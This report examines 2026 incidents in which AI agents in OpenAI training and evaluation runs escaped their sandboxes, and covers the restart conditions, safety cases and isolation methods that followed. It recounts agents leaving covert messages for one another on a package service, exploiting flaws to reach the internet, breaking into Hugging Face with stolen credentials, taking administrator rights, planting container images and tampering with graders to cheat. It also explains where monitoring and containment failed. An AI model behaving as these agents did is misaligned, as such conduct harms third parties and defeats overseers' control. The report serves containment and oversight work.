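# Security conditions for restarting paused AI training and tests: isolation, network limits, monitoring and outside checks

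## Why AI companies halted their own training and tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies found that models they were training or testing had reached computer systems outside the environments built to contain them. Some of the companies stopped work in response. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which halted parts of its training, testing and internal use of models between July and October. It made restarting that work conditional on stronger isolation, tighter network limits and continuous monitoring.

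The halts involved frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies stop and restart workloads, which are single computing jobs that run a model, such as a training run, an evaluation or a data-processing task. A halted workload is one the company has stopped for safety or security reasons and that may not run again until it meets stated requirements, called restart conditions.

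### Training, evaluation and inference

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training changes them. Most of OpenAI's halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights towards behaviour that scores well. Evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, without changing the weights. Inference means running a model to produce outputs. It happens when a customer uses a chatbot, and also during RL and evaluation, because a model must produce outputs to attempt a task. A company that stops some kind of inference in its research clusters may therefore also stop a lot of training.

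For many of the tasks, such as editing a slide deck, fixing a program or analysing a spreadsheet, the model writes commands that a computer must execute. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for the model's code and actions. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is usually called an agent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, each run in the company's research environment had its own container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the core of its host's operating system. Each container had a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software.

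The trouble came from installing software. Ordinary programs depend on packages hosted on public servers, so an agent with no network access cannot do much ordinary programming. OpenAI compromised by using an internal package service, a third-party product called Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet so that the containers did not have to. Some workloads could also read web content through a centrally controlled cache.

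ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation at the centre of the July incident, measures whether a model can find a weakness in a piece of software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's customers get models with production safeguards: classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and in some products a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the blocking classifiers because it wanted to know the most the model could do, and a filter that stopped the model halfway would have hidden that. The company also needs the unfiltered score to decide how strong the filters should be at release.

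This is a good argument for switching off safeguards that block or steer the model, but a much weaker one for switching off those that only observe it. Chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated review of a model's written reasoning together with its actions, can alert a person without affecting the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors of this type did not run on the July evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the company tested models on hard ExploitGym tasks with the safeguards in observation-only mode, so it is evidently possible to monitor such tests without blocking or steering the model.

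OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the missing safeguards, which were the standard ChatGPT instructions and supporting software, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

### The July 2026 incident

The first signs came from training runs. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it relied on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there in the attempt. On May 12, an agent in another run, missing a different file, left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had it. By May 13, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using the package service as a message board.

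On May 26, agents exploited a weakness in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time, but the leaders who handled the security response in July had not learned that the communication between agents was significant.

Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service on June 26. A security tool flagged suspicious scanning the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By July 4 the agents' traffic had crashed the service. Responders found the compromise on July 5, took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, but the restart lasted less than a day.

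On July 8 agents reached the public internet again, through a different weakness in the rebuilt service, and set up a new message board. Most of the activity came from copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and had never planned to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sold to customers, which ran with reduced safeguards for the test. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold ExploitGym solutions. On July 10 one of them found 14 working, publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board.

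Between July 11 and July 13, the agents used those credentials together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production machines, take full control of at least one, and download four private code repositories. They went from a first foothold to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents that joined the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that used the message board.

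OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later stressed that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to cheat with. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack gained them nothing. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, but some had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

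Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual account activity in its research network, where agents were by then taking administrator control of a cluster. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21. The July 19 alert, the first to lead to the discovery of that role, came six days after the main intrusion ended and was triggered by the agents' actions against OpenAI, not by their attack on Hugging Face.

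Quite different kinds of control failed along the way:

- Network limits. Direct internet access stayed blocked, and on July 9 the outbound controls refused an agent that tried it. The agents got out by indirect access, which means reaching a forbidden network through a permitted service that can itself reach it.
- Separation between runs. Agents with unrelated tasks could read and write in the same place.
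- Credentials. Many workloads shared a single credential for the package service, and agents managed to turn it into administrator rights.
- Isolation from the host machine. Two agents separately took control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox on July 9. Ten days later others broke out of a container on the package service's own host, using a flaw that was already public knowledge.
- Monitoring coverage. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a test on a known case, and OpenAI had by then used the same incident to sharpen at least some of its monitoring.
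- Escalation. People saw warning signs in May and June and did not stop the work.

The record also helps explain why OpenAI went on to halt training as well as the cyber tests. A leak in an RL run can teach the model to look for more leaks, in addition to giving the current agents a way out as it would in an evaluation. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. The grader often rewarded agents for answers they got by unintended means, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one contributing run and found that agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased.

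### OpenAI's halts from July to October

OpenAI's five halts overlapped. Two came straight after the incident. Two more applied to RL on models that OpenAI intended to release or build on, and these had a second cause, an unreleased model called Astra. In early August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release and introduced stricter controls for testing it (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for handling dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The fifth halt followed another escape in September.

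The first four rows below are based on OpenAI's technical report, *Path to Astra*, Forlini's article and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August 18 post that disclosed the RL pause. For the last row, Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's account of what stopped, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the end date. Qianlong, a Beijing news site, reported what continued and what happened to the affected run in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

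| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | When work restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July stop on code-running and internet-capable inference | The Hugging Face incident | Inference with frontier models on the research clusters, wherever a model was able to run code or go online through its tools | Runs with neither ability; customer products | Workload by workload; many Astra workloads were still waiting on August 18 |
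| July 25 stop on the research model | The model's leading part in the incident | All training and inference of that model and of models derived from it | Work on other models, under new controls | OpenAI has announced no restart; it encrypted the model and restricted access to it |
| Two-week RL pause, disclosed August 18 | The incident, plus early evidence about Astra's cyber capability | RL training on the latest models intended for release | Customer products and other research | After two weeks, at smaller scale and under stricter controls |
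| Hold on the largest planned RL run | The same two causes; OpenAI wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour and a safer training environment first | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | August 28; some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1 |
| September 20 to October 1 | An agent in a training run reached the public internet through a gap in network filtering | The affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service through which developers use OpenAI's models | October 1; the affected run itself was not to restart |

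OpenAI described its largest run as on hold on August 18 and again on August 26. *Path to Astra* then gave August 28 as the date on which the company restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused". These almost certainly refer to the same run, although the earlier description was of a run that was only planned and so could not be restarted. The September halt came less than a month later and covered all training of OpenAI's most capable models, which on its face includes this run.

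OpenAI's explanations of the August pause also differ slightly. Forlini reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Two weeks later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The August 18 post names both the incident and Astra, and both probably contributed to the pause. The incident had shown that the containment did not hold, and Astra, a more capable model, would have to work inside it.

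Forlini called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. That may be true of training, but OpenAI had earlier taken an internal model offline for a time to build new safeguards, as the newsletter thezvi noted. In a July post, OpenAI said that when this model reached the limits of its sandbox, it often kept looking for ways to act outside it.

The September escape was smaller than the July one. An agent on a search task was supposed to send traffic only to an offline web cache (a stored copy of web content), but it reached a public chatbot service and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the lapse to a configuration error. OpenAI announced the resumption on October 23, three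 weeks after the halt ended, and by then it had barred all internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Other companies also had configuration failures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that in mid-August Anthropic nevertheless considered a pause unnecessary if its safeguards were followed. By late September, according to Qianlong, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system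 after an outside testing company misconfigured the test, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office (2026) posted in August.

In July, OpenAI's agents defeated controls that were in place by finding flaws nobody knew about. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, and to a large extent in OpenAI's September escape, the controls were missing or incomplete. These two kinds of failure call for different restart requirements. Stronger sandboxes help against unknown flaws but do little about missing or incomplete controls. To catch those, someone has to check that the settings are what everyone believes they are.

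### Two directions of containment

The main purpose of security at AI companies used to be stopping outsiders from stealing their models. In a 2024 account of how it protected its research infrastructure, OpenAI emphasized protecting model weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. An older companion post by OpenAI described the adversary as sophisticated cyber threat actors pursuing a strategic technology. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024) listed identity management, role-based access, and secure networking among the company's security measures.

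In July 2026 the danger came from the model itself. *Path to Astra* describes two ways a highly capable model could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. OpenAI notes that the second risk applies during internal development as well as after release.

Defences designed against thieves are poorly suited to a model, because it starts inside them and the company has deliberately given it a computer and the ability to run code. Hundreds of copies of the model may be running, and they can pass discoveries to one another. The company cannot simply lock the model out, because training and tests require it to work.

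Preventing theft of AI models still matters. After the incident, OpenAI moved copies of the research model into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. Measures against theft also overlap with measures to contain the models themselves. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including some for the company's own security tools, the kind of information an outside attacker would also have wanted. Limits on outbound access, the ability of a workload to send traffic beyond its own environment, hinder both a thief taking weights out and a model trying to reach someone else's servers.

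Which parts of a system a company can safely trust depends on whether it is guarding against thieves or against the model itself. An internal package service looks like a security measure against thieves, because it means the containers don't have to connect directly to the internet, but it is also the model's most likely way out. OpenAI's revised design for its research clusters allows for the possibility that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised, and uses several independent layers of control to keep one failure from opening a route to everything else.

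## How a halted run is cleared to start again

In July 2026 OpenAI tried two ways of restarting halted work. Early in the month it repaired the flaw that agents had exploited and switched its cyber evaluations back on two days after finding the compromise. That restart failed within a day. From July 20 it stopped a whole category of work and let each workload resume only after checking it individually. Much of this later procedure makes most sense as a response to the first failure.

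### The July 7 restart

According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders who examined the package service on July 5 found an unauthorised user account and unauthorised package stores. They also found that scripts that could run commands had been added and settings had been changed. They took the service offline, then preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send to it. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the service. The cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again on July 8.

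The repairs were sensible but limited. They dealt with how the agents had obtained administrator rights, and the agents needed a different flaw to get out on July 8. But to restart safely, OpenAI needed to know whether agents could reach the internet through the package service, and it could not learn that by fixing one flaw. Agents had already exploited two separate flaws in the service, one in May and one in June, so a third was a realistic possibility, though the July responders may not have known about the May flaw.

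The review also missed the communication between agents. The staff who investigated the suspicious scanning on June 27 had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the response in early July did not know about it or understand why it mattered. They therefore did not set out to stop agents in separate runs from communicating. Within a day of the restart, agents had found a new way to leave one another notes.

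The research model had trained while the earlier leaks were open and may well have learned to look for more. Repairing the package service could not undo any such habit. In an assessment of OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed the decisions for which OpenAI's nonprofit parent should have to answer, including how quickly to resume work on "the same models upon partial remediation".

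OpenAI's account of those three days includes repairs and a restart, but no attempt to attack the rebuilt service before the restart. The agents then found the next flaw in only about a day, while working on something else. A deliberate search with the same models might have missed that flaw, which JFrog did not know about either, but it would have had a fair chance of finding it first.

### Stopping a whole class of work and letting it back

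After July 20 OpenAI no longer tried to judge which runs were dangerous before stopping them. Its technical report, its August 18 post and the guidelines it published in September together give the following sequence, although the steps overlapped in practice:

1. Stop everything in the risk class. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. It also halted frontier inference on its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.
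2. Restore a limited safe path. At first OpenAI denied all outbound access to workloads in its container system. It required each of them to run in a micro virtual machine, a small virtual computer with its own operating-system core. It cut these workloads off from the package service, then removed the service from that system entirely.
3. Review each workload. Staff decided case by case whether a job could run safely under the new controls.
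4. Move the workload to a hardened environment if it cannot. This could mean substantial engineering work, and many jobs waited weeks for it.
5. Turn on monitoring for the workloads that require it.
6. Obtain approval. The September guidelines give this step to several senior leaders.
7. Run, with the possibility of another halt. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest priority is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

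The first step is difficult because a company can stop only the work it knows about. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, they found another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from the same family that was still running with little traffic. A restart procedure depends on an accurate inventory of models and jobs, which OpenAI evidently did not have in July.

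OpenAI also cleaned up more thoroughly than it had at the start of the month. Closing the original hole had not been enough, because earlier agents had left key material in a readable part of the package service's storage. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator rights. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package stores that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage.

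### The five conditions for re-enabling a model

According to its technical report, OpenAI decides separately for each workload whether it can restart, and requires "restricted-environment, network, prompt, monitoring, and review guardrails". The measures the company took in July and August show what these guardrails involve.

The environment condition concerns where code runs. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that executes model-written code, and for other software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a grading program could be vulnerable to an agent's finished file even if it only opens the file.

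The network condition limits what the workload can reach. OpenAI aims to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks. The July 7 restart would have failed this requirement because agents could get out by compromising only the package service.

The prompt condition covers the instructions that a model receives with its task. The July evaluations ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products use, and restoring them was part of the change that could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Such instructions are easy to add, but they work only if the model follows them. They can therefore make an escape attempt less likely, but they cannot stop one.

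Monitoring is meant to catch what the other measures miss. When OpenAI restarted its riskiest work, the cyber evaluations, on July 7, the automated monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on them, so OpenAI could see little of what the agents were planning.

Under the last condition, review, a workload does not restart just because it belongs to a category that looks safe. OpenAI kept its internal version of ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. During review, information about past incidents also has to reach the people making the decision, which did not happen in early July.

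### Stricter requirements for Astra and cyber work

The safeguards a workload needs to meet these conditions depend on the model and the task. The underlying rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capability is released. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

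OpenAI applied this rule to Astra on August 7, when, according to Axios, it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company did not wait for proof that the model was Critical. That seems right, because the tests that might provide the proof are among the dangerous workloads.

The following rules come from OpenAI's August 18 post. "Sol capability" refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that had the smaller role in the July incident.

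| Workload | Security requirement | Monitoring requirement |
|---|---|---|
| RL training or evaluation with tools, using a model of Sol capability or higher | Stronger isolation if the workload executes model-written or other untrusted code | Required |
| Any inference with tools using Astra, including outside RL and evaluation | Strictest level | Required |
| Work with cyber models, and any other cyber-related workload | Strictest level | Required if one of the rows above also applies |

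A weaker model can therefore need the strictest security if its task is to break into software. Such a task has the model practise the skills it would need to escape, and evaluators often remove safeguards to see what it can do.

The new monitoring requirement does not cover a Sol-level model that uses tools for something other than RL or evaluation, such as processing data. OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents, so some of this work had other oversight. For Astra, the company closed the gap by requiring monitoring for all inference that uses tools.

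Companies also send models to outside testers, whose test environments may be less secure than their own. For Astra, OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. It would be safer to require these controls before a partner receives the model, because a recommendation is weaker than a restart condition and an outside company's misconfigured test led to Meta's incident.

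### Why safety and alignment work moved first

On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for a hardened environment. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

The likely reason is that other restarts depended on the results. OpenAI was holding its largest planned RL run until smaller training runs and evaluations provided more evidence of aligned behaviour. If those had been restarted last, the company would have had to either keep the large run on hold for much longer or restart it without the evidence.

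OpenAI's rule gives safety and alignment workloads an earlier place in the migration but does not exempt them from the security requirements. This priority is sensible only if safety work has to meet the same requirements as other work, because ExploitGym, which led to the worst escape of the year, was itself a safety evaluation.

### The October 1 restart

The September halt came only weeks after OpenAI had tightened its controls, and it was another test of the procedure. RL training and internal inference with frontier models resumed on October 1, after what KSL described as additional safeguards were put in place.

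Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the main condition for restarting was that frontier models have no internet access during training. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), work resumed in offline environments after 11 days.

OpenAI had already intended the run that escaped to use only stored copies of web pages, so for that run this was not really a new rule. The actual setting was wrong, so a restart had to depend on better enforcement as well as a stricter policy. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several layers of isolation, which the company's strongest models then tried to break. KSL mentions this testing but doesn't say when it started, so it is unclear how much OpenAI had completed before October 1.

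An offline rule, which forbids any live connection, is simpler to state than the August requirements, and a violation is easier to recognise. Under the August requirements, reviewers must understand the interactions among many services to decide whether one compromised service could open a path to the internet. But an offline rule does not guarantee that no path exists. On October 22, three weeks after the restart, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

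OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model involved. Qianlong had reported during the halt that the affected run would not restart. This was more cautious than OpenAI's July 7 decision to return the same models to use in a repaired environment. Abandoning the run means losing the computing time already spent on it, but continuing would require hard-to-obtain evidence that the model had not learned to look for ways out.

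### Safety cases for training

On September 28, while the halt was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a particular system is safe enough to release for a particular use. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, when there may be no plan to deploy anything.

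The most detailed account of the guidelines comes from a Chinese financial journalist, Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation has to cover three parts of the system:

- Alignment training. The team should show how it reviewed its data and adjusted its graders, and how it found and repaired tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. It should also track whether the model recognises that it is in a test and changes its behaviour accordingly.
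- Containment. The argument should cover both the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, with continuous red-teaming (authorised attacks to find weaknesses). The company should keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring. The monitors should catch a high proportion of the known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff should have a fixed time in which to acknowledge a high-priority alert. If nobody does, the affected run should pause automatically.

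Once the documentation exists, another staff member looks for flaws in its argument, independently assesses the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the claims in the documentation.

Approval holds only while the case behind it remains valid. The company should have a plan ready to pause every run that relied on that case if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new vulnerability. Under this rule, the June compromise of the package service would have cast doubt on the containment of every workload that depended on the service for it, and the July 7 restart would have needed a new argument that the rebuilt version was safe.

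Ifeng's (凤凰网) *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds a requirement about misaligned models. OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything such a model was used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can remove the effects, which would remain if it only stopped the model. In July OpenAI had already stopped models derived from the research model, but tracing data and grades is a broader and probably much harder job.

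The dissent report is perhaps the most useful of these ideas because it gives someone the job of saying that the argument is wrong, but that person must feel free to say so. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing by OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. This is one side of a dispute, but such fear would weaken dissent reports even if every team wrote one.

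OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It does not think it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not foresee. Rigor is especially hard to achieve during training because training changes the model, whereas a certified aircraft stays much the same. An argument based on how the model behaved in the first week may be out of date by the third.

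In September, the guidelines were also still recommendations that OpenAI was only beginning to put into practice. KSL's account of the restart three days later mentions safeguards but no safety case. By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. The run had not begun, so this was a postponed start rather than a halted workload.

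According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision.

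The delay has a standard and a date, but only the date is specific. The passage does not name a test that the company must pass or a result that would keep the run on hold in January. The words "at least" allow a longer delay if the work is unfinished, but they do not commit Anthropic to one.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate a much smaller effect. The forecasters' model gives a median estimate of 2 to 3 days for the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities, which they think is slightly too low. The delay is short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits.

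They expect a shorter delay, described in the same essay, to have a greater effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

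These estimates concern time, but Anthropic's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Depending on what the company fixed, the six weeks could have been worthwhile even if they delayed dangerous capabilities by only two days.

### Conditions that a run can fail

A run under a restart condition stays stopped until the required work is done, while a run under a pause that expires starts again when the time is up, even if the work is unfinished.

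By this test, OpenAI's review of individual workloads was a real condition for at least some of them. Many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August, four weeks after the halt began, and a few smaller experimental runs were on hold in September. OpenAI has announced no restart for the July research model, and it abandoned the run that escaped in September.

The two-week RL pause is harder to classify. OpenAI announced it after the fact and listed the work it had done in the meantime, which included hardening and attacking its research environments and extending its monitoring. The pause may have ended because that work was good enough, or because two weeks was all the schedule allowed. The largest RL run is somewhere in between. OpenAI stated in advance what kind of evidence it wanted but gave no threshold in its August 18 post, and the run started ten days later. Outsiders can't tell from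 this how close the run came to being refused.

Anthropic's delay looks most like a pause with an expiry date, because outsiders could check only whether the company kept to the date. That would change if the company published its target standard and its reasons for thinking it had met it.

Even a restart condition that a run can fail may be the wrong one. OpenAI's August requirements kept a lot of work on hold, but an agent still reached the internet in September. Lifland has a related objection to making development wait for proof of safety. He argues that the science of risk assessment is so immature that contested judgement calls are unavoidable, and he sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. People can at least check a numerical cap or a date without agreeing on how safe a model is.

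That is a good reason to add fixed limits, but they cannot replace restart conditions after an escape, because waiting until a set date does not show whether the package service has another flaw. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legal requirements that would go further than the company's own delay. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model. The government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk, so it could refuse a run due to start in January.

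## Isolating the code that a model runs

A model produces only text, so the risk begins when a computer runs that text as a command. How far any damage can spread depends on the boundaries around that computer, which OpenAI's environment condition is meant to strengthen.

### From the model to the machine

Suppose an agent writes a short program to add up a spreadsheet column. The model runs on servers with specialised chips, and the program leaves those servers as plain text. Supporting software recognises the text as a command, sends it to a sandbox, usually on a different machine, and returns the result to the model.

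In the sandbox, the operating system runs the program as a process, with its own area of memory that other processes normally cannot read. To open a file, send data or start another program, the process must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a process that exploits a flaw in the kernel can control the machine too.

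A container limits what a group of processes can see and use. A virtual machine also gives them a separate kernel. Both run on a host, the physical computer. Hosts usually belong to a cluster, a group of machines managed by the same software. An agent that controls a host can generally reach every container and virtual machine on it, and an agent with administrator rights over the cluster can start workloads on any of its machines.

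OpenAI's agents crossed several of these boundaries on July 19. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that used a kernel flaw to escape one of the package service's containers could then move to other connected machines. In a separate run, agents with administrator rights over a cluster started a container with the host's files attached, so the container no longer isolated them from the host. They also used stolen credentials for OpenAI's cloud accounts to create public entry points that may have exposed part of the research system to the internet.

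### Containers, gVisor and micro virtual machines

OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared the main kinds of sandbox in a public talk on July 1, a week before agents got out through the rebuilt package service. The Stack, a technology news site, later summarised the talk.

The simplest method is to run the model's command as an ordinary process on the host. This is fast, but the model's code calls the host's kernel directly. Containers also share the host's kernel, but they use three Linux features to reduce this exposure. Namespaces hide other processes, files and networks. Control groups cap the processor time and memory that a workload can use, and a filter called seccomp can block chosen system calls.

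gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, puts a filtering layer between the container and that kernel. It intercepts many of the system calls and deals with them itself. A micro virtual machine relies on features of the processor to keep its own kernel, called the guest kernel, apart from the host.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | What one flaw can expose | Cost in speed and convenience |
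|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The kernel, and any files and networks that permissions allow | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel | Almost none |
| Ordinary container | The kernel | The host and every other container on it | Little slowdown; most software runs unchanged |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, but behind a filtering layer | The filtering layer; an attacker usually needs a further flaw to take over the host | Slower for programs that make many system calls; some software does not work |
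| Micro virtual machine | The hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and a few simulated devices for storage and networking | One sandbox, if the flaw is in the guest kernel; the host, if it is in the software or devices outside | More memory for each sandbox and a slower start than a container |

Bhardwaj argued that micro virtual machines were clearly the best option. An agent that takes complete control of the guest kernel still controls only its own sandbox. Micro virtual machines are also more convenient when agents need administrator rights, as they often do to install software or start a server, because granting those rights is much less dangerous when the agent has its own kernel. akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, describes the general difficulty as restricting an agent's permissions while letting it perform many privileged actions.

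The overheads in the last column look small for one sandbox, but RL can involve very many sandboxes. Bhardwaj still put security first, because "System tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches." One such trick is to save the state of a running sandbox and restore or copy it later, so that the system doesn't have to set up every sandbox from scratch.

He did not claim that escape was impossible. The difficulty of escaping depends partly on how much host software the agent can attack, and an ordinary virtual machine exposes a lot of it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough, and that even running one with a display gives an agent more to attack. Firecracker, a widely used micro virtual machine, contained the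 agents to some extent but still had weaknesses, according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026). InfoQ concludes that companies need both minimal virtual machines and fast patching. The July 19 escape from a container supports the case for fast patching, since the kernel flaw was already public.

### Software that handles the model's output

When the agent finishes its spreadsheet, the file leaves the sandbox. A grader opens it, and other programs may convert, display or store it. If one of those programs has a flaw in how it reads files, a specially made spreadsheet could cause it to run the agent's commands outside the sandbox, with whatever rights that program has.

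Agents broke into Hugging Face in much this way. They uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in the servers processing them, first to obtain credentials and later to run commands. The strength of the agents' own sandbox made no difference at that stage.

Graders face the same risk. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to put malicious code into the grader's container to hide how they had obtained an answer. In an earlier training task, an agent had to recreate a software library and could submit test inputs to the hidden original. A weakness in the testing interface let it write files into the environment where the original was stored. The agent copied the original into its submission and received a positive reward.

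This is why OpenAI's August requirement for stronger isolation extends to software that model outputs could compromise. A grader should run in its own sandbox, hold no valuable credentials, and start from a clean state for each submission. It is less clear how far the rule should extend, because nearly every research tool, including those staff use to review agents' actions, eventually processes model output.

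### Shared services, credentials and standing privileges

Even an intact sandbox can fail to contain an agent that can send commands to a more powerful program outside it. OpenAI's package service was such a program, and agents used it to reach the internet and store files.

The service stored container images, the templates from which a system starts containers, and this created a danger separate from internet access. On July 9, agents used a flaw in the service to save their own image under the name of a trusted one. If the evaluation system had later started a container from that name, it would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but one compromised store could have put hostile code into otherwise secure sandboxes.

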